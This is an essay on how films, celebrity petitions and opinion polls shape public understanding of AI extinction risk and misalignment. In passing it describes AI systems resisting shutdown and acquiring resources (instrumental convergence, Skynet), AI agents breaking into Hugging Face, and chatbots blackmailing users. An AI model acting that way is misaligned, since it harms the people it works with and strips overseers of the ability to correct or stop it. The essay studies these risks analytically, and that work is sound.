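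Baum and Prior studied American television of the 1990s and early 2000s, when talk show guests had a few minutes between advertisements. Entertainment programs can now give a scientist far more time than a news bulletin does. In October 2025 the comedian Jon Stewart interviewed Hinton on his podcast for more than an hour, and Hinton used much of it to explain, step by step, how a neural network learns to recognize a bird. The length of a conversation may matter more for understanding than whether the host is a journalist or a comedian.

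### Nuclear war and climate change on screen

A film gives a warning even more time, and sometimes an enormous audience. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023), David Craig, a television producer who wrote a book about the film, says its makers wanted the largest possible audience for an urgent message and reached more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

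Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the film's audience at more than 80 million. Many people had expected it to turn the public against the arms race. The researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after, and found very little change in attitudes.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that opinion polls had given the wrong impression. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war, whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it, and what their opinions on policy were. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the film made nuclear war more salient.

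The two findings are compatible because a film can make people think about a danger more often without changing what they want done about it, especially if they already knew the danger was terrible. *The Day After* also did little to explain what might cause a nuclear war, since it deliberately left unclear which side fired first.

ABC followed the film with a discussion among six eminent men, including Carl Sagan. Postman thought it was close to the best television could do, but that it still failed. Each guest got about five minutes. Postman found Sagan's statement the most coherent, but it rested on at least two doubtful assumptions that nobody challenged, apparently because no guest wanted to use his own minutes on someone else's argument. Famous AI researchers on a television panel would also be tempted to leave each other's assumptions unchallenged.

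Craig's book is subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. The best evidence for such a large claim is President Reagan's reaction. He saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty also required Soviet agreement, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed.

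The climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) took far more liberties with science, showing a new ice age that arrives within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults after its release. Of those who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see it, although Leiserowitz tried to allow for such differences. Only about one adult in ten saw the film in a cinema, too few to shift national opinion, but it got more than ten times as much news coverage as the IPCC's 2001 report.

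In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the same film. Viewers came out more anxious about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to act. But they also thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events than they had before, and they found it hard to tell the science from the fiction. Watching New York freeze may have made the whole idea seem like fiction. This is good reason to doubt that a thriller about AI would prepare the public for the real risks. LeCun already dismisses an AI takeover as science fiction, and a spectacular film could make that description seem more apt.

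*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is closer to the coverage of Hinton, because it was a documentary in which a famous man explained a danger. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed some people before they saw it and others afterwards. Those surveyed afterwards knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned, and were more willing to cut their own emissions. In a second study, she followed up with viewers a month later and found that this willingness had not necessarily led to action.

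The economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of carbon offsets, which people buy to cancel out some of their emissions, in areas near a cinema that showed the film and areas farther away. In the two months after the release, purchases near those cinemas rose by 50% relative to the other areas. He found little evidence that the people who had bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

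The film's effect on knowledge is the most encouraging of these results, since it suggests that a celebrity can teach people how something works if the film gives him time to explain it. Al Gore had an easier task than Hinton, however, because he could show measurements of carbon dioxide and photographs of shrinking glaciers, while there are fewer pictures to illustrate misalignment. Trippenbach and colleagues point to a related difference between nuclear war and AI. Audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many older viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

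The nearest equivalent for AI is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. That makes the film episodic in Iyengar's sense, though it follows an anxious parent instead of a scientist. According to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, his anxiety matters more to the film than technical rigour, and people who follow technology will learn little from it. But the reviewer thinks Roher made it for a mainstream audience. Roher interviewed sceptics such as the researcher Emily Bender as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so a viewer may get a better picture of the disagreement than from a news story about Hinton alone.

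A panel at Dartmouth College discussed the film after a screening in May 2026. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), the panel turned from predictions of superintelligence to how society should build and regulate AI, and who benefits. This shows how one film can start a conversation about policy, but a college panel is weak evidence of what ordinary viewers learned. A study like Jessica Nolan's, asking viewers about misalignment before and after the film, would be cheap to run.

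### The Terminator's off switch

Most people had seen dangerous AI in films long before they read about it in the news. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines three very different sources, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

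Trippenbach and colleagues think that such films help people imagine losing control of AI, but that killer robots and the heroes who defeat them may lead audiences to put an AI takeover in the same category as comic-book villains. They also cite work by Petruzzelli and colleagues (2024) on *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, as evidence that popular fiction influences how people discuss technology. That influence could improve or worsen understanding, depending on which episode people have in mind.

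The robot image also misrepresents AI risk by suggesting that the danger comes from a machine with a body and a grudge. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were software and had no grudge, and the damage they did would not make a striking photograph.

Films sometimes explain the danger better than the news stories that borrow their imagery. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military system Skynet attacks people after its operators try to switch it off, which is a crude version of the argument about instrumental goals. When an editor illustrates an article with the film's metal skeleton, the frightening image appears without Skynet's reason for attacking.

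The effect of the pictures is less clear. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 study that Americans who had watched more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but their views on such weapons might have influenced which films they watched. Hou and colleagues found in experiments that humanlike wording made little difference to opinions after one reading, and they left open whether it has a gradual effect over years. The same could be true of robot pictures. Another picture of the Terminator above an article probably has very little effect on a reader who has been seeing the character since childhood.

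### A prince and a prohibition

Famous people can also support a warning by signing it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark heads, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am.

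The organizers' release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), puts the scientists first. Bengio and Hinton head its list of names, and Harry and Meghan appear further down as “digital safety advocates”. The institute's website dates the release to the following spring.

Many newsrooms reversed the order and put celebrities first in their headlines. Fortune's headline for O'Brien's Associated Press report began with Harry and Meghan and mentioned no AI scientist. Fortune's own story, Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025), listed the scientists last, by nickname. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put Hinton second. Even Transformer, a newsletter that specializes in AI, named Meghan Markle first in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon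 and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Other headlines did not mention royalty, such as The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. AFP's story ran under two headlines, as the Associated Press report on Anthropic's hacking models later would. The Jakarta Post used *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The other headline began with "Celebrities, AI giants", which is a more serious problem than misplaced emphasis because readers could take "AI giants" to mean companies such as OpenAI and Google, which the statement was aimed at.

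Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) had a headline about the demand that named no one, but the pictures above the text showed Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. CyberScoop, which covers computer security, opened with the ban and its two conditions and mentioned Harry and Meghan in the next paragraph. These few stories can't show what most outlets did, but they do show that an outlet could cover the petition without making its celebrity signatories the main subject.

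The articles usually explained what the signatories wanted, whichever of them led the headline. O'Brien printed the whole 30-word statement and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal was not a ban “in the usual sense” but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Fortune's other article was less exact. It said the letter called on the leading laboratories to halt their work, which implied that they might do so voluntarily. The signatories asked for a prohibition, and Tegmark told O'Brien he hoped the US government would step in.

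The articles explained the danger much less well. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* introduces the demand with concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction. It does not explain how any of these would happen, and neither does O'Brien, who quotes the list. Nolan came closest to the distinction that matters by quoting Bengio's wish for systems that can't harm people, “whether through misalignment or malicious use”, but neither Bengio's statement nor the article defined the terms. Readers who already understood them learned that Bengio cares about both, while other readers probably passed over the phrase.

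Some celebrity quotes made the explanation worse. Fry said that superintelligence would “by definition” be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The usual definition requires only that it outperform people at most mental tasks. Alignment researchers are still working on whether people could control such a system, but Fry's wording implies that the definition settles the question. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt sensibly distinguished AI tools that help to cure diseases from AI that imitates humans, but then complained about AI that might “groom our kids”. That is a real worry about existing chatbots, and banning superintelligence would not remove it.

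Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence also needed checking. The institute's poll found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated way of developing advanced AI, and Tegmark apparently counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. In the same poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Nolan reported both numbers, one just after the other, without pointing out the difference.

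The argument for including celebrities is that they reach people scientists don't. Tegmark told O'Brien that arguments about AI had mostly been “the nerds versus the nerds” and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. AFP counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the statement's website later listed 71,390. Some of them may have signed because of Harry. The organizers wanted Bannon and Beck on the list to appeal to President Trump's supporters. That appeal could matter more than fame, because experiments on scientists and partisan endorsements suggest that people trust a warning less when it seems to belong to one party. A list that includes both Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser is difficult to dismiss as the work of one side.

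A signature shows that somebody accepted the demand, and for a petition that may be enough. The same names are less useful in a news report, where each one takes up space. O'Brien's report has eight paragraphs on who signed and what they thought, and none on how people could lose control of an AI system. He could have begun to explain this in one sentence, by saying that a system with a task to finish has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

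## Surveys and trends: what people believe about AI risk and how well they understand it

Polls about AI are easy to misread, as Tegmark's 95% shows, because they measure different things but get similar headlines. Concern is how worried people are when a pollster brings AI up. Salience is how high they rank it among all the problems a government could deal with. Understanding is whether they can explain what might go wrong and why. American pollsters measured concern many times in 2026 and salience occasionally, but they don't seem to have tested whether people understand misalignment.

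### Three-quarters concerned, a quarter expecting extinction

The highest figures come from questions that are easy to agree with. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

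The share is much lower when the question is whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The magazine The Argument polled them between 29 May and 3 June. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap between 27% and 73%, although the breach of Hugging Face also happened between the two polls.

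Headlines can widen such gaps. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Landymore (2026) covered what appears to be the same poll, which Politico had published, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The headline writer chose the word "terrified", but a person who sees a moderate risk may be worried without being terrified.

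The two other big polls of that autumn covered human control of AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% called the pace of development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

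People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs rather than rogue systems. A truck driver from rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. His fear is common. In a survey by Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. The Pew Research Center found similar pessimism about jobs in 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In a poll described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, American voters who were asked to choose leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control.

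### Worried, but about other things first

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. About 2% expected extinction and did put AI in their top two, so roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could move these figures by a few points, but expecting AI to kill everybody seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people considered AI a leading political issue.

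Jain's headline says these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. They may also think that extinction is a long way off or that no politician can prevent it, or they may have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. Some may have said "likely" without having thought much about the risk before the poll.

The Seismic Foundation found much the same in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60% said in this and other polls that they were concerned about losing control of AI. Similar shares were concerned about its effect on human relationships (60%) and jobs (57%).

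AP-NORC's question about human control is weaker evidence of salience because people could rate every goal highly. Most also thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, limit environmental harm and grow the economy. In the polls by The Argument and Seismic, people had to choose between issues, but both polls came before the Hugging Face breach, so AI may rank higher now.

### The test that is missing

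In a CBS News (2025) survey, 67% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is. But *AI Literacy & Communication*, a review for journalists by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes a widespread lack of understanding of what AI can and can't do. It also says that experts haven't agreed on what "AI literacy" should include or how to measure it, and it lists the effect of current reporting on that literacy as an open question.

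Pollsters don't seem to have asked people to define alignment, or to distinguish an AI system's own misbehaviour from a criminal's use of it. There is therefore no survey evidence on whether coverage built around famous scientists leaves readers afraid but ignorant, or whether Hinton and Bengio have taught the public how misalignment works.

The nearest thing to a test is a Quinnipiac question about which of two dangers concerned people more. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Most people were thus willing to choose between something like misuse and something like misalignment. But because the question supplied the distinction, the results can't show whether respondents would have thought of it unaided, or could explain why an agent would harm anybody without being told to.

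Other polls don't separate human misuse of AI from AI acting on its own. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the pollster asked whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons of mass destruction or "blackmailing users". The weapons example suggests human misuse, while an AI that blackmails its own users is presumably acting without human direction. The 63% who said yes could have had either risk in mind, or both. The difference may not matter to an advocacy group, which also asked about making companies prove their systems safe, a measure that would help with both risks. So would the independent safety standards that 86% supported in Quinnipiac's poll. Support for these measures therefore can't show whether people's policy views fit the particular risk they fear.

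The word "safe" can also mean different things. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and inaccurate output was a main reason people gave in their own words. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is a nuisance, but the error may have nothing to do with misaligned goals. A news report that placed the two-thirds figure beside a warning from Hinton would suggest that the public shared his fear, when many of those who distrusted AI were complaining about mistakes.

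Civiqs' method could fill the gap cheaply. CBS could follow its question about models acting on their own with "How do you think that might happen?" Coders could then separate answers that describe a system resisting being switched off so it can finish a task from those that describe a hacker, a robot uprising or a wrong answer about the weather.

Measuring readers' concern can't replace such a test, because concern doesn't rise or fall consistently with knowledge. A frightened reader may have fully understood Bengio's essay or read only the headline. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. But in the paper's own survey, where 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public each rated 15 of 71 possible developments, the experts saw lower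 risks and greater benefits than the public did.

### The public and the experts

The Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts many of the same questions. The table gives figures from Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
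| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| Highly worried about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly worried about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |

The typical expert is more optimistic about AI than the typical citizen, and much more optimistic than a reader of Hinton's interviews might guess. But these survey questions are about daily life, and an expert who looks forward to better medical diagnosis and expects to benefit personally can still think that a future system might escape human control. Among the specific worries, experts and the public differ most over jobs, a concern that has little to do with the scientists' warnings about extinction.

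*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey found that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

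Field also asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue some of the same subgoals whatever their final goals are, and it is the general idea behind Bengio's instrumental goals and Hinton's subgoals. For example, a system that manages a railway timetable and one that searches for new drugs can't finish their work if somebody switches them off, and both could do more with extra computing power. If they plan far enough ahead, both have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, although nobody gave either of them the goal of survival.

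The idea links an ordinary training error to loss of control. If it is right, engineers can predict dangerous behaviour without knowing which wrong goal a system has learned. But it describes a tendency, which training might overcome, for example by making a system value human correction more than finishing its task.

Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even for the alignment problem, 33% had never heard of it or knew only the name. It would be unreasonable to expect newspaper readers to understand these concepts better than the experts did.

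Yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some people evidently accept the idea without knowing its name, so a fair test of public understanding should measure whether people can explain the idea rather than whether they know the term.

Field argues that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, such as an explanation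 of alignment by Stuart Russell, their opinions hardly changed. A few pages are a weak treatment, but the result does not support the idea that explaining the argument would change sceptics' minds.

Only about 10% of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Field also cites a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which covered thousands of researchers. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. That makes Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% a common view in the field, though probably a minority one.

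A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Whether this contradicts Field's 78% largely depends on the question asked. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can agree that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about something else. One of Field's respondents named a form of misuse, "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", as the most pressing current risk.

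### One expert from each side

Field's main finding was that 78% of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 22% did not. If a reporter covers this finding by quoting one expert from each side, the minority makes up half the experts in the story, about 2.3 times its share in the survey. To match the survey's split closely, the reporter would need to quote nine experts, seven from the majority and two from the minority.

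A reporter who picked two of these experts at random would get one from each side about one time in three (2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.34), compared with one time in 27 for the economists on the carbon tax. So quoting both sides here still distorts expert opinion, but less than the false balance in the early climate stories did.

The same experts look much more divided on other questions:

| Statement | Agreed | Did not agree | Smaller side's share in a one-each story grows by | Chance that two random experts differ |
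|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 83% | 2.9 times | 28% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% | 22% | 2.3 times | 34% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 65% | 1.4 times | 46% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 57% | 1.2 times | 49% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 49% | 1.0 times | 50% |

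The last two columns follow from Field's percentages. A story that sets Hinton against LeCun on whether the danger is overstated therefore comes close to the actual split, but the same pairing would mislead readers about whether the danger deserves any attention. Reporters need to cite a survey that asked the question their story covers, because an accurate figure for a different question will mislead readers.

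"Did not agree" also includes people who were neutral, so the 78 to 22 split overstates the opposition. If half of the 22% had no opinion, only 11% would oppose the statement. A story with one expert on each side would then make opponents half the experts quoted, about 4.5 times their actual share, and leave out the undecided.

### What moved opinion?

The best evidence that public warnings can shape how people think of AI comes from before ChatGPT. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. Neri and Cozman found that users who associated AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened that could explain the change, and they traced it to experts who had taken public positions.

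Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined the AI warnings of 2014 to 2018 and found that they came from prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Stephen Hawking, who became prominent in British coverage of AI risk in 2014, fits that description. If Galanos is right, the Twitter evidence is better evidence of the influence of fame than of expertise, and it doesn't show how much Hinton's better credentials add. Twitter users also weren't typical of the public. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, so it may have prompted both the famous men's warnings and some of the tweets.

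Search data suggest that attention of this kind fades quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and were otherwise very low. The British government's AI summit that November made little difference. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a far larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news about the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until then.

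Trippenbach and colleagues favour campaigns about everyday harms, and these data support that view, but they acknowledge that search data are volatile and only a rough proxy for salience. People rarely search for what they think they already understand. A reader moved by the 2023 statement might have searched for Hinton's name, or remained a little more worried without searching for anything. Unprompted mentions of AI as an extinction risk had risen by April 2023, so some people had it in mind before the peak.

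In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to roughly half in 2023, the year Hinton left Google and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared. The share has barely moved since. It was 51% in the comparison with experts. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports about half in another survey, which TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts at 52%. But 2023 was also when millions of people first tried ChatGPT. Any of these events could have caused the jump, and so could the stories about jobs and cheating that came with them.

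The polls from autumn 2026 are even harder to interpret. News of the break-ins by AI models, Coxon's resignation and Hinton's briefing of senators all came between July and mid-September, and the polls on human survival and human control followed within weeks. Quinnipiac's release begins by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the incidents and the people warning about them. The break-ins may have frightened people regardless of who commented on them, and they also gave reporters a reason to call Hinton. In that case, concern and coverage of famous scientists would rise together even if the scientists had persuaded nobody. Newsrooms may also print more warnings because their readers are already worried.

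It isn't clear how much opinion changed. The headline of a September Reuters report, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), suggests a sharp rise in anxiety. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before any of the break-ins.

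Polls about the pace of AI are equally confusing. In February, 63% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who chose "too quickly" was 75% in Pew's poll and about 65% in AP-NORC's. That apparent drop may be due entirely to how the two organizations handled uncertainty, so comparing the polls can't establish a trend.

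A better design would use an event that pollsters can see coming. A pollster could question people before and after a scheduled television interview with Hinton, as researchers did with *The Day After*, and compare regular viewers of the channel with other people:

effect of the interview = change among viewers − change among non-viewers

If concern rose from 60% to 68% among viewers and from 58% to 63% among everyone else, the interview would account for about three points of the increase among viewers and the rest of the week's news for five. This assumes that concern would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the interview, which would be doubtful if another break-in made the news that week and viewers followed it more closely. The same telephone calls, made before and after the interview, could include an open question about how an AI might cause harm that nobody intended.
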